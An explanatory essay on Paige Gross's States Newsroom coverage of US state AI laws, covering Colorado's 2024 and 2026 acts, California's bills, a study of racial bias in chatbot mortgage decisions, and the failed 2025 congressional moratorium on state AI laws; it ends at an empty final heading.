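# Paige Gross's reporting on state AI laws, deepfakes and federal preemption

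## Paige Gross, States Newsroom and the background to state AI laws

Paige Gross is a Philadelphia-based journalist who covered technology for States Newsroom, a nonprofit network of news sites in US state capitals, from 2024 until the spring of 2026. In those years state legislatures passed dozens of laws on artificial intelligence (AI) while Congress passed no general AI law, and in 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop the states from enforcing theirs. Gross covered the dispute as a news reporter, and the opinions in her stories are those of the legislators, lawyers, company founders and researchers she quoted.

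### Career

Gross studied journalism and history at Temple University in Philadelphia, where she edited the student newspaper. She then spent two years covering crime, murder trials and breaking news in New Jersey. In June 2019 she became lead Philadelphia reporter for Technical.ly, a news site about local technology companies, with almost no background in the subject. In her farewell column, she recalled telling the site's chief executive that she had no special desire to write about technology, and having to look up the term "seed round" (an early investment in a startup) in her first weeks. She said she had written nearly 1,400 stories in four years and that the people in them interested her more than the tools.

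Gross was a staff reporter at Technical.ly from 2019 to 2023, including one year as senior reporter, according to the site's *Author Archives*. Trade notices of her later moves describe her less exactly, as a senior reporter there for four years. By the end she was doing less daily news and more trend stories and "deep dives", according to Talking Biz News' *Gross departing Technically Philly after four years*.

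States Newsroom advertised for a national technology reporter in *Staff Openings*, arguing that most coverage of generative AI appeared in industry publications and never reached state policymakers or ordinary readers. It asked for weekly trend and feature stories as well as spot news, with at least five posts a month, in language that people without technical knowledge could follow. A grant paid for the job until 30 June 2025 and could possibly be renewed. Gross was still writing for the network that October.

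Chris Roush, who reports on hiring in business journalism, announced Gross's appointment in *States Newsroom hires Gross as national tech reporter*. The job advert mentions 39 state news sites, a number the network reached in early 2024 after opening outlets in North Dakota and Utah, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *This nonprofit has newsrooms in all 50 state capitals* (2024). Her AI stories for the network begin on 18 July 2024 with *States strike out on their own on AI, privacy regulation*. States Newsroom therefore hired her in the first half of 2024 or very shortly afterwards, not in 2023, the year she left Technical.ly.

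Gross stayed at States Newsroom for about two years. Roush (2026), in *CIO Dive hires Gross to cover enterprise tech and AI*, announced on 6 April 2026 that she was joining CIO Dive, a trade publication for the executives who run companies' technology, so her new beat is business use of AI. Her States Newsroom coverage ends before the state laws and court rulings of summer 2026.

### One story, many copies

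States Newsroom's affiliates are small newsrooms in individual states, usually with four to six reporters and each under its own name, such as Colorado Newsline, the Ohio Capital Journal and the Washington State Standard. As of April 2024, it had partnerships with independent nonprofits such as the Texas Tribune and CalMatters in the 11 states where it had no newsroom of its own. The network also runs a national website, News from the States, and owns Stateline, a news service that follows policy trends across states. The Pew Charitable Trusts, a large foundation, had housed Stateline for two decades before transferring it in 2023 with a $3 million grant, as reported in Nieman Lab's *Pew's Stateline finds a new home with nonprofit States Newsroom* (2023).

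Stateline's executive editor, Scott Greenberger, told Nieman Lab that national groups push the same policy in several state capitals at once, so a reporter who covers one legislature may not notice that a bill there is "part of something bigger". AI bills are well suited to national coverage because legislators in dozens of states were working on similar problems within a couple of years of each other, and few local newsrooms had anyone free to compare all the bills.

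Gross worked for the national operation, but her stories also appeared elsewhere. In its advert, States Newsroom promised publication on News from the States and all 39 state sites, and said that other publications had reprinted the network's stories almost 100,000 times in the previous year. Anyone may republish the stories for free. The *Republishing guidelines* from News from the States ask for a link back and credit to the author and original outlet, and they let editors shorten a story or adapt it to their house style.

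Republished copies can mislead a reader who finds them before the original. Some affiliates posted her stories three to five days late. The credits also vary. Route Fifty, a site for state and local government workers, credits her comparison of AI laws in California and Colorado to States Newsroom. The Kiowa County Press, a local outlet in Colorado, ran Gross's *California v Colorado* with a credit to Colorado Newsline. An Ohio paper credited the Ohio Capital Journal for Gross's *How tech affected ‘the information environment’ of the 2024 election*, whose original headline has "impacted" instead of "affected". The Kiowa County Press' *Midterm elections will likely see increased effects of misinformation* omits her name and credits only "Utah News Connection".

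The safest date for any of her stories is therefore the one on News from the States. A few days can matter, since her May 2025 story on the proposed ban on state AI laws appeared one day after a House committee advanced the measure. Copies of a story in ten states are still one report, because they share the same reporter and interviews.

Some media watchdogs accuse States Newsroom of left-wing bias because of its donors. They point to the Hopewell Fund, which has left-leaning backers and incubated the network before it became a separate nonprofit in 2019. CJR found that many of the larger donors do lean left, though the network has also taken money from center-right groups such as the Indiana Chamber of Commerce Foundation. Reporters told CJR that the national office wanted progressive-leaning contributors for the commentary pages. Gross wrote for the news side, which the network keeps separate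 and describes as nonpartisan. The accusation of bias is still a reason to look at whom she quoted in each story and what those people stood to gain.

### Her beat and her main stories

In this job, Gross covered much more than legislation. The standard biography that Tri-Cities Business News printed with her work describes her beat as government regulation of new technologies, their place in everyday life and what people should know to use them. Route Fifty's *Author Archive* includes her stories on police use of facial recognition, the power demands of data centers, financial scams that use AI, a hack of a school software company, AI guidelines for city employees, and President Trump's $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, which many technology companies use to hire foreign workers. She also wrote about the demand for AI skills in hiring and about federal advice to employers on using AI.

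Among her stories on AI law, bias and elections are these nine, with their dates on News from the States:

- 18 July 2024: *States strike out on their own on AI, privacy regulation*, a survey of state AI laws by type.
- 15 August 2024: *AI will play a role in election misinformation*, on fake videos and images in the presidential election year.
- 10 October 2024: *As AI takes the helm of decision making*, on racial bias in automated decisions such as mortgage approvals.
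- 8 November 2024: *How tech impacted “the information environment” of the 2024 election*, a first look back, three days after the vote.
- 13 May 2025: *California v Colorado*, on one state's single broad law and another's step-by-step approach.
- 15 May 2025: *U.S. House Republicans aim to ban state-level AI laws for 10 years*, on the proposal in the federal budget bill.
- 1 July 2025: *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*, on the defeat of that proposal.
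- 11 July 2025: *AI poses threats of discrimination and violations of civil liberties, ACLU says*, on warnings from the American Civil Liberties Union.
- 15 October 2025: *Midterm elections will likely see increased effects of misinformation*, on experts' expectations for the 2026 campaign.

### Why states write AI laws

Under the US Constitution, federal law takes precedence over state law, so Congress can override state laws on a subject by legislating on it. Lawyers call this preemption. Until Congress acts, a state may regulate AI much as it regulates lending or insurance, within constitutional limits. After the Senate removed the proposed ban in July 2025, states remained free to enforce their AI laws, as the law firm Faegre Drinker told its clients in *States Stay in the Driver's Seat* (2025).

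In her July 2024 survey, Gross described federal bills that would have restricted high-risk AI models, created new regulators, required companies to be open about their systems, or made them liable for harm to consumers. None had passed. A bipartisan group of senators had published a nonbinding roadmap for AI policy that May. Rachel Wright, a policy analyst at the Council of State Governments, suggested to Gross that the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had added to the urgency in the states, since it was the first generative AI system many people had used.

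Krista Griffith, a Democratic state representative in Delaware, told Gross that states should not wait to act on AI. She argued that a state that does nothing falls behind in understanding how people use AI, then fails to prevent harm and may miss ways to improve government services. Others worry that heavy regulation will hold back innovation. Some state legislators would prefer one federal law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California Democrat who had her own AI bill, told Gross in May 2025 that as a regulatory lawyer she favored a federal approach, but did not expect this Congress to deliver what Californians wanted.

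By July 2024, Gross reported, 28 states had passed nearly 60 AI laws. Wright had counted 29 laws late in 2023, so the total roughly doubled in well under a year, if the two counts used the same definition. Gross's total includes a broad range of laws, which makes it a fair measure of legislative activity but a poor measure of how many rules an AI company had to obey. Her largest group, with measures from 15 states, brings officials, companies and academics together to study or oversee AI, sometimes only as a council or working group. Another 13 measures concern data privacy, including Griffith's Delaware act, which lets residents see, correct and delete the information that companies hold about them, whether or not an AI system ever uses it. Only four measures appear under protection from discrimination. Gross lists Colorado's broad 2024 law with the oversight bodies instead, although elsewhere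 in the same story she describes it as a law against consumer harm and discrimination by AI systems.

Counts of bills need the same care, since most bills never become law. Heather Morton of the National Conference of State Legislatures, which tracks state legislation, told Gross that legislators had introduced more than 300 AI bills in the first half of 2024. By mid-May 2025, the organization had counted at least 550 for that year, across 45 states and Puerto Rico. Legislators have introduced 464 bills on chatbot safeguards and AI in health care alone since 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*.

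The term "algorithmic discrimination" recurs in these laws. It means unlawful unequal treatment of people that results from the use of an automated system, for instance when loan-screening software turns down Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same finances. In 2024 Gross described it more loosely, writing of AI systems that can contribute to different treatment by race, ethnicity, sex, religion or disability, without saying whether that treatment breaks the law. Griffith's example in the same story is a different problem, in which a person loses a mortgage because of an algorithm's mistake and has no way to appeal. A system can make such mistakes without discriminating against anyone, so a law that addresses one problem may do little about the other.

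A deepfake is a convincing computer-generated image, video or recording of a real person. Deepfake laws show why people call state AI law a "patchwork", since the same campaign video can be legal in one state and illegal in another. Before the 2026 midterms, 29 states had election deepfake laws in effect, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026), and courts had permanently blocked those of California and Hawaii. Minnesota and Texas prohibit political deepfakes only for a set number of days before an election, while Maryland's ban applies all year.

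Such differences cost national companies money, a point that opponents of state rules emphasize. Andrew Gamino-Cheong, a co-founder of Trustible, predicted to Gross in 2024 that the patchwork might push Congress into clear federal action. He had a commercial interest, since Trustible sells software that helps organizations comply with AI rules. His forecast was half right, because the pressure led within a year to an attempt to suspend the state laws, but with no federal rules to replace them. In mid-2026 comprehensive federal legislation was still "elusive", according to *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) by MultiState, which tracks state legislation. MultiState also noted that several states had passed similar laws that year on companion chatbots, which keep up a personal relationship with the user. This weakens the complaint about patchworks, because it shows that states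 can converge without Congress, at least on a narrow subject.

Congress's first law on AI deepfakes, the Take It Down Act, covers only sexual images shared without the consent of the person shown, as Axios' *Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes* (2026) explained, and it sets no standard for election material. State lawmakers also narrowed their focus in 2025, turning from broad laws like Colorado's to disclosure rules for particular uses and technologies, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025).

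## Comprehensive AI laws in Colorado and California

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to enact a comprehensive AI law, meaning one that sets duties for AI systems across many sectors. California regulated AI through a series of narrower laws. Gross covered the Colorado law in July 2024 and compared the two states in May 2025. Between those stories she reported on an experiment in mortgage lending that tested for the kind of discrimination Colorado wanted to prevent. The legislature replaced the Colorado law in May 2026, before it took effect.

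### The July 2024 survey

Gross sorted state AI laws into seven groups. Besides the oversight bodies, privacy laws and anti-discrimination laws, she listed four laws that make businesses disclose their use of AI, two on AI in schools, eight on elections and two on computer-generated sexual images. Her lists contain 51 different measures from 25 states, but her text gives totals of nearly 60 laws and 28 states. At about the same time, MultiState's *Lessons for AI from the Data Privacy Debate* counted 17 states with laws on election deepfakes and 20 with laws on sexual deepfakes, so her total is probably too low.

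Gross briefly described Colorado's law as a set of duties for developers of "high-risk" systems that help decide on hiring, banking and housing. She omitted deployers, the businesses that use such systems on people, although the law gave them more duties than developers. She also wrote that Colorado had "just signed into effect" the law, but its main duties would not begin until February 2026.

Logan Cerkovnik, who runs the Denver company Thumper.ai, called the bill "wide-reaching" but well-intentioned. He asked whether it moved the law from actual discrimination to "the risk of discrimination before it happens". Gross then turned to Krista Griffith, who asked how she could appeal if she lost a mortgage because of an algorithm's mistake, and called for such decisions to be traceable. Cerkovnik commented around the time the bill passed and Griffith spoke as a legislator in another state, so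 the two were not debating each other. Gross quoted no lender or employer that would have had to comply, and no civil rights group.

### What Senate Bill 24-205 required

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to any AI system that made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in one. A decision was consequential if it materially affected a person's access to education, jobs, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or the price of them. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted the decision and could change the result. A score that a human loan officer considered would usually have met this test.

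The act defined algorithmic discrimination to include unlawful "impact" as well as unequal treatment, so a system that disadvantaged a protected group could break the rule even if it didn't use race or sex as an input. Developers and deployers both had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of such discrimination. Cerkovnik was therefore right that the duty applied before anyone suffered harm.

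Developers also had to:

- give deployers documents on the system's purpose, training data and known limits, and on how they had tested it for discrimination;
- publish a summary of their high-risk systems and of how they managed the risks;
- notify the attorney general and known deployers within 90 days of learning that a system had caused discrimination or was reasonably likely to have done so.

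Deployers had to:

- run a risk-management program, judged against a recognized standard such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency;
- complete an impact assessment of each system at least once a year, and another after any substantial change to it;
- review each system every year to make sure that it was not causing discrimination;
- tell people about the system before using it on them, and explain unfavorable decisions;
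- report any discrimination they discovered to the attorney general within 90 days.

Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the risk program and impact assessments under certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and fines were $20,000 per violation, according to S&P Global (2026).

### The Lehigh mortgage study

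Gross's October 2024 story reported on an experiment at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania in which chatbots recommended refusing more Black mortgage applicants than otherwise identical white ones. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) started with 1,000 real loan applications from the 2022 data that US lenders must disclose. They made six versions of each, labeling the applicant Black or white and assigning a credit score of 640, 715 or 790, which produced the 6,000 sample applications in Gross's story. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. Two versions of an application with the same credit score differed only in the race label, so only the label could explain a consistent gap between them.

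The model was 8.5 percentage points less likely to approve the Black applicants, about the same effect as lowering a white applicant's credit score by 120 points. It also suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for them. Both gaps were larger for weaker applications. At a credit score of about 654, a Black borrower with an average-sized loan would pay roughly $34,500 more in interest over 30 years than an identical white borrower.

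Gross got the direction and rough size of these results right, but some details are wrong. She wrote that white applicants were "8.5% more likely" to be approved, but the gap was 8.5 percentage points, which is closer to 10% in relative terms. Her list of the models tested omits GPT-4 Turbo, which produced the main figures. Results for the other models varied widely. GPT-3.5 Turbo approved 74% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, while a 2023 version of GPT-4 approved 87% of both. She also reported that telling the chatbots to "use no bias" left virtually no discrepancies. This was true of approvals, but the gap in interest rates shrank by only about 60%.

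The experiment's larger limit, which the researchers acknowledge, is that lenders are not allowed to consider race and are unlikely to show it to a model. Co-author Donald Bowen told Gross that race can still influence a decision through information such as credit scores and zip codes. His team tested part of this in an August 2025 revision, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, by replacing the race label with names associated with Black or white borrowers, or with cities that have larger or smaller Black populations. They again found gaps. In a separate comparison using real borrowers, when the model was not told the borrower's race, the racial gap in its suggested interest rates disappeared after the team accounted for credit risk.

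The unexplained gap also seems fairly small among human lenders. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo report in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* that measurable risk factors explain most of the racial difference in refusals, leaving a gap of one or two percentage points.

Tests of newer models do not repeat the 2024 pattern. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found racial bias in loan decisions by Claude Sonnet 4 and QwQ-32B, but it favored minority applicants. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 approved mortgages equally for applicants with typically Black and typically white names, though it still found bias in the model's internal workings. *MortarBench* (2026) tested a different mortgage task, identifying foreign transactions in an applicant's bank statements. Seven models labeled transfers as foreign in 15.7% of cases when the sender had an English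 name, and far more often when the name came from another language.

The 8.5-point gap is therefore a result for one model from early 2024, and is weak evidence of the size or even the direction of bias in the systems lenders might use now. Later results still support the regular audits that Bowen and his coauthors recommended, as Gross reported, because bias varies so much by model and task. Colorado's 2024 law would have required yearly reviews for many lenders.

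The October story did not mention this. Gross listed four states with laws against algorithmic discrimination, and for Colorado she cited a 2021 act on insurers. Besides Bowen, she quoted Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who wanted federal standards, and Karianne Lisonbee, a Utah Republican whose law requires human review when courts use risk scores. No lender or AI company responded to the findings.

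### How a refused applicant could have appealed

Griffith would have had no rights under the Colorado act, which protected only Colorado residents. But suppose a woman in Denver applies for a mortgage, and the lender's AI system gives her a low score because its data include a debt she has already repaid.

Under the 2024 act, the lender would have had to tell her before the decision that it was using the system, and for what purpose. After refusing her, it would have had to give her the main reasons, including how far the system contributed, what type of data the system processed and where the data came from. She could then have corrected the mistaken debt and appealed, with a human reviewing the appeal if technically feasible. If the lender ignored her, she could have complained to the attorney general. She could not have sued under the act, but she would have kept any claims under other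 laws.

That answers Griffith's question only for some mortgages. A bank or credit union counted as compliant if its regulators examined it under AI rules at least as strict as Colorado's. The act also exempted the use of systems developed or approved by entities that the Federal Housing Finance Agency supervises. These include Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders and supply widely used software for assessing applications. The Denver applicant's right to appeal might therefore have depended on whose software assessed her application. A lender claiming an exemption had to prove that it qualified.

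### Colorado and California in May 2025

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the 2024 bill with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and a sponsor of the bill, tried to do so with SB 318, a clean-up bill he developed with industry and civil groups. The legislature adjourned on 7 May 2025 without passing it.

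Six days later, Gross published her comparison with California. Arsen Kourinian, a partner at the law firm Mayer Brown, told her that companies objected more to the law's vagueness than to its existence. His example was the exemption for "narrow procedural tasks", which the law did not define. Software that sorts job applications by date is plainly procedural, but a tool that discards incomplete applications also affects who gets considered, and the act gave no test for whether such a tool was exempt.

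Ryan Thompson, a technology lawyer at Hogan Lovells, said one broad law gives everyone the same terms and obligations, while narrower laws can be clearer about particular parts of the industry. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator, preferred to legislate step by step because a law that is too broad may lose its focus.

Gross's main example from California is a poor match for Colorado's law. She called SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, a "similar, wide sweeping bill", but it would have required safety testing of costly AI models to find out whether they were likely to lead to mass deaths, endanger infrastructure or enable severe cyberattacks. Colorado's law was about discrimination in ordinary decisions. A state could sensibly adopt either law without the other, so Newsom's veto is weak evidence of whether California would accept rules like Colorado's.

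Bauer-Kahan's Automated Decisions Safety Act, which Gross also mentioned, is the better comparison. It was one of two AI bills she was advancing in May 2025; the other dealt with children's use of chatbots. Her 2023 bill on automated decisions, AB 331, would have required impact assessments and let people sue over AI discrimination, but it died in committee, as The Dispatch reported. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, had objected that the bill's definitions could cover low-risk technology, according to Axios (2023). This suggests that California lacked a broad law partly because its legislature had rejected one, not only because it preferred small steps.

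Gross quoted Teri Olle of the advocacy group Economic Security California, who had helped develop SB 1047, about the bill's veto. Olle described decision-makers' attitude as "not here, not now". Gross also reported that 64% of California voters who work in technology supported the bill, but did not name a poll. The other sources were Rodriguez, Bauer-Kahan, the two lawyers and Jeff Le, who runs a technology policy consultancy. Gross reported the complaints of Colorado businesses secondhand and quoted nobody speaking for the applicants and tenants the law was meant to protect.

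### Colorado's replacement law

Gross wrote in May 2025 that the Colorado law would take effect as written the following February, which was the legal position at the time. The law outlasted a proposed congressional moratorium that threatened to block its enforcement, but the law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that legislators later postponed it to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, CFO Dive reported. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

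Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. The bill had broad bipartisan support, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk programs and the yearly impact assessments. Discrimination claims fall under Colorado's existing civil rights laws, with fault divided between developer and deployer. The act also narrows the exemption that Kourinian criticized, so that a "narrow procedural task" is now exempt only if it produces no prediction or inference about a person and does not materially influence the decision.

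For the refused applicant in Denver, the two laws compare as follows:

| | 2024 law (never in force) | 2026 law (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Colorado residents | Colorado residents, and others seeking an opportunity in Colorado |
| Explanation | Main reasons, the system's role, types and sources of data | The decision and the system's role within 30 days; more about the system and its data on request |
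| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not scores or predictions |
| Human review | If technically feasible | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Banks | Exempt if under equivalent AI rules | No general exemption |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, usually after 60 days to fix the violation |

Griffith's right to a human review is weaker in one respect, since a lender can now argue that reviews cost too much. But any reviewer must have training and the power to overrule the decision, and may not simply defer to the system. The act has no exemption for software from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. A lender can use the refusal notice that federal law already requires, as long as the notice includes everything Colorado asks for. She could use these rights if she applied for a mortgage on a house in Colorado.

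Thompson, who had warned Gross that a broadly written law could be hard to implement, told S&P Global a year later that the revision lightened the burdens on companies but was unlikely to reduce the law's scope much for real business uses. Colorado still has one law for many sectors, but it no longer requires companies to look for discrimination before someone complains.

### California's later laws and Connecticut's 2026 law

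In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It covers the same subject as the vetoed SB 1047 but imposes lighter duties. The Automated Decisions Safety Act did not pass the state Senate that year, despite the "traction" Gross had reported in May. California has rules on AI in employment and, like Colorado and Connecticut, requires notice before an employer uses such tools, Rachel Marmor of the law firm Holland & Knight told S&P Global.

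Connecticut, which Gross had named among the states that came close to a law like Colorado's, passed Senate Bill 5 in 2026. The law combines narrow rules on AI in employment, companion chatbots, watermarks for AI-made content and protection for whistleblowers at leading AI developers. Workers and job applicants gain rights over the personal data that automated tools use, and employers must disclose whether mass layoffs they report under federal law are related to AI.

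Gross wrote in 2025 that Colorado's law could be a lesson to other states. So far it has mostly made them cautious. Marmor said many states avoided broad bills on algorithmic discrimination in 2026 because of federal pressure to deregulate. She expects what they do next to depend partly on whether Colorado's new law avoids the legal and political trouble that ended the first one.

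## The federal attempt to block state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of state AI laws into President Trump's main budget bill. Seven weeks later the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Gross reported the start and end of the attempt in two stories, but gave little space to the Senate procedure in between, which changed how the measure would have affected states. Trump pursued the same aim by executive order that December, and Congress was still working on new versions in the autumn of 2026.

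### The House version

*State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) quotes the provision, Section 43201(c), under which "no state or political subdivision may enforce any law or regulation" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) gives the very broad definition of automated decision systems, which included any process derived from statistics, data analysis or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. Ordinary credit-scoring software would probably have qualified.

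In her story of 15 May, Gross mentioned only one of the moratorium's exceptions, for laws that remove legal obstacles to AI or make it easier to use. States could have kept enforcing laws that treat AI like any other technology doing a comparable job, and could have charged reasonable fees on the same basis. They could also have enforced laws with criminal penalties, according to Tabin (2025), in *Written Testimony on behalf of the National Conference of State Legislatures*. The moratorium would therefore have blocked Colorado's yearly reviews of AI systems but not a general ban on discrimination in lending. Gross's statement that it would nullify all of California's AI legislation was too strong.

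House Republicans attached the ban to $500 million for modernizing federal computer systems with commercial AI. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued in committee that "no one believes that AI should be unregulated" but that Congress should do the regulating. The provision did not require Congress to regulate AI. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a technology policy group, told Gross that many in Congress had long wanted a federal law to override the states. He saw the "complete lack of any regulatory structure" to replace the state laws as new.

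Forty state attorneys general from both parties made a similar objection in a letter to Congress. They wanted federal rules on testing and transparency for high-risk systems alongside state laws. Brianna Titone, a Democratic sponsor of Colorado's law, told Gross by email that ten years was "astronomical" given the speed of AI development. Frazier and Thierer list Governor Polis, who had signed that law, among the moratorium's supporters, but Gross did not mention his position.

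The story's other quotations came from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had told a Senate committee that America's light regulation helped its technology companies succeed. Gross took Obernolte's and Altman's remarks from public hearings. Everyone who commented to her directly opposed the moratorium or defended state laws, so readers got a much fuller account of the objections than of the case for it.

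### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

Republicans used a budget bill to avoid a Senate filibuster, in which opponents block a bill by refusing to end debate. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, but budget reconciliation, a fast-track procedure for budget measures, needs only a simple majority. Under the Byrd rule, however, as Frazier and Thierer explain, any senator can object to a provision that has no effect on the budget or only an incidental one. If the parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on procedure, agrees, the provision is removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it.

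The House version was vulnerable to such an objection because a ban on enforcing state laws neither spends nor raises federal money. Supporters could point to the accompanying $500 million, but states would have had to obey the ban even if they received none of it.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, needed to tie the ban more closely to the budget. His committee's text of 5 June added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which pays states to extend internet access. The government could withhold that money from any state that regulated AI during the next ten years. This turned the ban into a condition on funding, so a state could have kept its laws by giving up the money.

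How much money a state would have to give up was less clear. The program already had $42.5 billion from a 2021 law. The parliamentarian asked the committee to make clear that only the new $500 million was at risk, according to Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*. The committee did so. The parliamentarian then ruled that the provision satisfied the Byrd rule, the libertarian magazine Reason reported in *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. If the $500 million were divided equally among 50 states, each would get $10 million, which a big state could easily refuse. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that vague drafting still gave the provision a wider reach than Cruz's team admitted.

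The broadband condition was part of the text released on 5 June, according to Cantwell's *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* and Reason. In her July story, Gross dated it more than three weeks too late, to the weekend before the vote. She also wrote that Republican senators first proposed the ban, although her May story had correctly traced it to the House.

### The compromise and the vote

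The moratorium's length and exceptions did change that weekend. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had worried about its effect on state laws that protect children and recording artists. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 gives people rights over simulations of their voices, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, listed it among the laws at risk. Blackburn and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and to exempt general laws on matters such as online child safety, deceptive business practices, and the use of a person's name, image or voice.

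Gross reported the shorter term and described the exceptions as covering laws to protect children or limit deepfakes. She left out the important qualification that an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, warned that this wording would cause lawsuits and fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who supported the moratorium, thought the exceptions made those laws safer. The legal group's worry seems reasonable, since a company could argue that any law written with AI copies in mind burdens AI disproportionately.

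Blackburn supported the compromise on Sunday and abandoned it late Monday, saying it could let technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She then sponsored the amendment to remove the moratorium, with Cantwell as cosponsor. Gross reported Blackburn's part in both the deal and the amendment but not why she changed her mind.

Gross put the vote on Monday night, but the log in Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025) shows that it ran from 4:09 to 4:24 a.m. on Tuesday, 1 July. The mistake probably came from Cantwell's press release, Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, which begins with "Tonight" and contains the statement that Gross quoted. The Senate had been sitting since Monday, so the mistake is understandable.

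Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, was the only senator to vote no. Cruz therefore voted to remove his own provision, so the margin exaggerates how many senators opposed it on principle. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, said in the statement Gross quoted that the vote reflected how unpopular unregulated AI is in both parties. The opposition before the vote is better evidence of that. It included 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republican senators valued their own states' AI laws or feared for the broadband grants.

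In July, Gross quoted only Reeve Givens and Cantwell, who had both opposed the moratorium, and took both quotations from prepared statements. Gross did not quote Cruz, Blackburn or the companies that had supported the moratorium. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), the moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and the White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it.

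Hall had told Gross in May that he doubted the measure would pass, because legislators would struggle to justify it in a budget bill about old computer systems. It did fail, partly for the reason he gave. Cruz found a form that satisfied the budget rules, but tying the moratorium to broadband money gave some Republicans another reason to oppose it.

### The arguments over one national rule

Frazier and Thierer argue that startups suffer most from the cost of a patchwork of state laws. They cite two bills, then pending in New York and Illinois, that would each have imposed its own reporting rules and regular outside audits on AI developers. Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, made a narrower argument at a conference covered in IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state level powers*. He said state privacy laws have become "manageable" for companies because they share many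 concepts, but a patchwork of rules for the most advanced models would be "really damaging".

This case is strongest for rules on how companies build models, because a developer normally trains one model for the whole country. It is weaker for rules on how lenders or employers use AI, since these businesses already adapt to different state laws. Alan Butler notes in Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI* that large technology companies have complained about a patchwork since California voters approved a privacy law in 2020. Rossen's remark that companies have learned to live with the privacy patchwork also helps his opponents.

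Hall's objection that Congress would remove state rules and put nothing in their place is harder to answer. Frazier and Thierer reply that Congress has done this before. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 stopped states from keeping companies out of the telephone business, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 blocked certain taxes on online commerce. Neither law created a new federal regime, so Hall overstated how unusual the moratorium was. But telephone companies already had a federal regulator in 1996, and the 1998 act dealt only with taxes. The moratorium would have suspended nearly all state rules aimed at a technology, which neither law did.

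Frazier and Thierer also argue that people would have kept much of their protection under the moratorium, because general laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products apply to AI too. They suggest that a state worried about biased lending could strengthen its discrimination law for all automated decision systems instead of singling out AI. That might not have worked, since the moratorium also covered automated decision systems. Cantwell's summary lists protections that general laws would not obviously replace, including the right in 17 states to opt out of automated profiling, bans on rent-setting software in Colorado and several cities, and rules on how state agencies buy AI.

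Some opponents of the moratorium accepted part of the case for uniformity. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed in May 2025 that a patchwork was bad for business and consumers, but said a moratorium would give Congress one more reason to delay, TechTarget reported. Rand Paul, a Republican senator from Kentucky, opposed it as federal overreach that would stop states from experimenting. Hung also argues for letting states test different rules, and proposes federal minimum standards that leave states a role.

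Much of the disagreement is about whether Congress would use the ten years to write its own rules. If it acted quickly, the moratorium would leave only a short gap before national regulation, but otherwise companies would have a decade with few AI-specific rules. Congress's record up to 2025 made the second outcome more likely, so Trahan's argument is stronger.

### Gross's later stories on preemption

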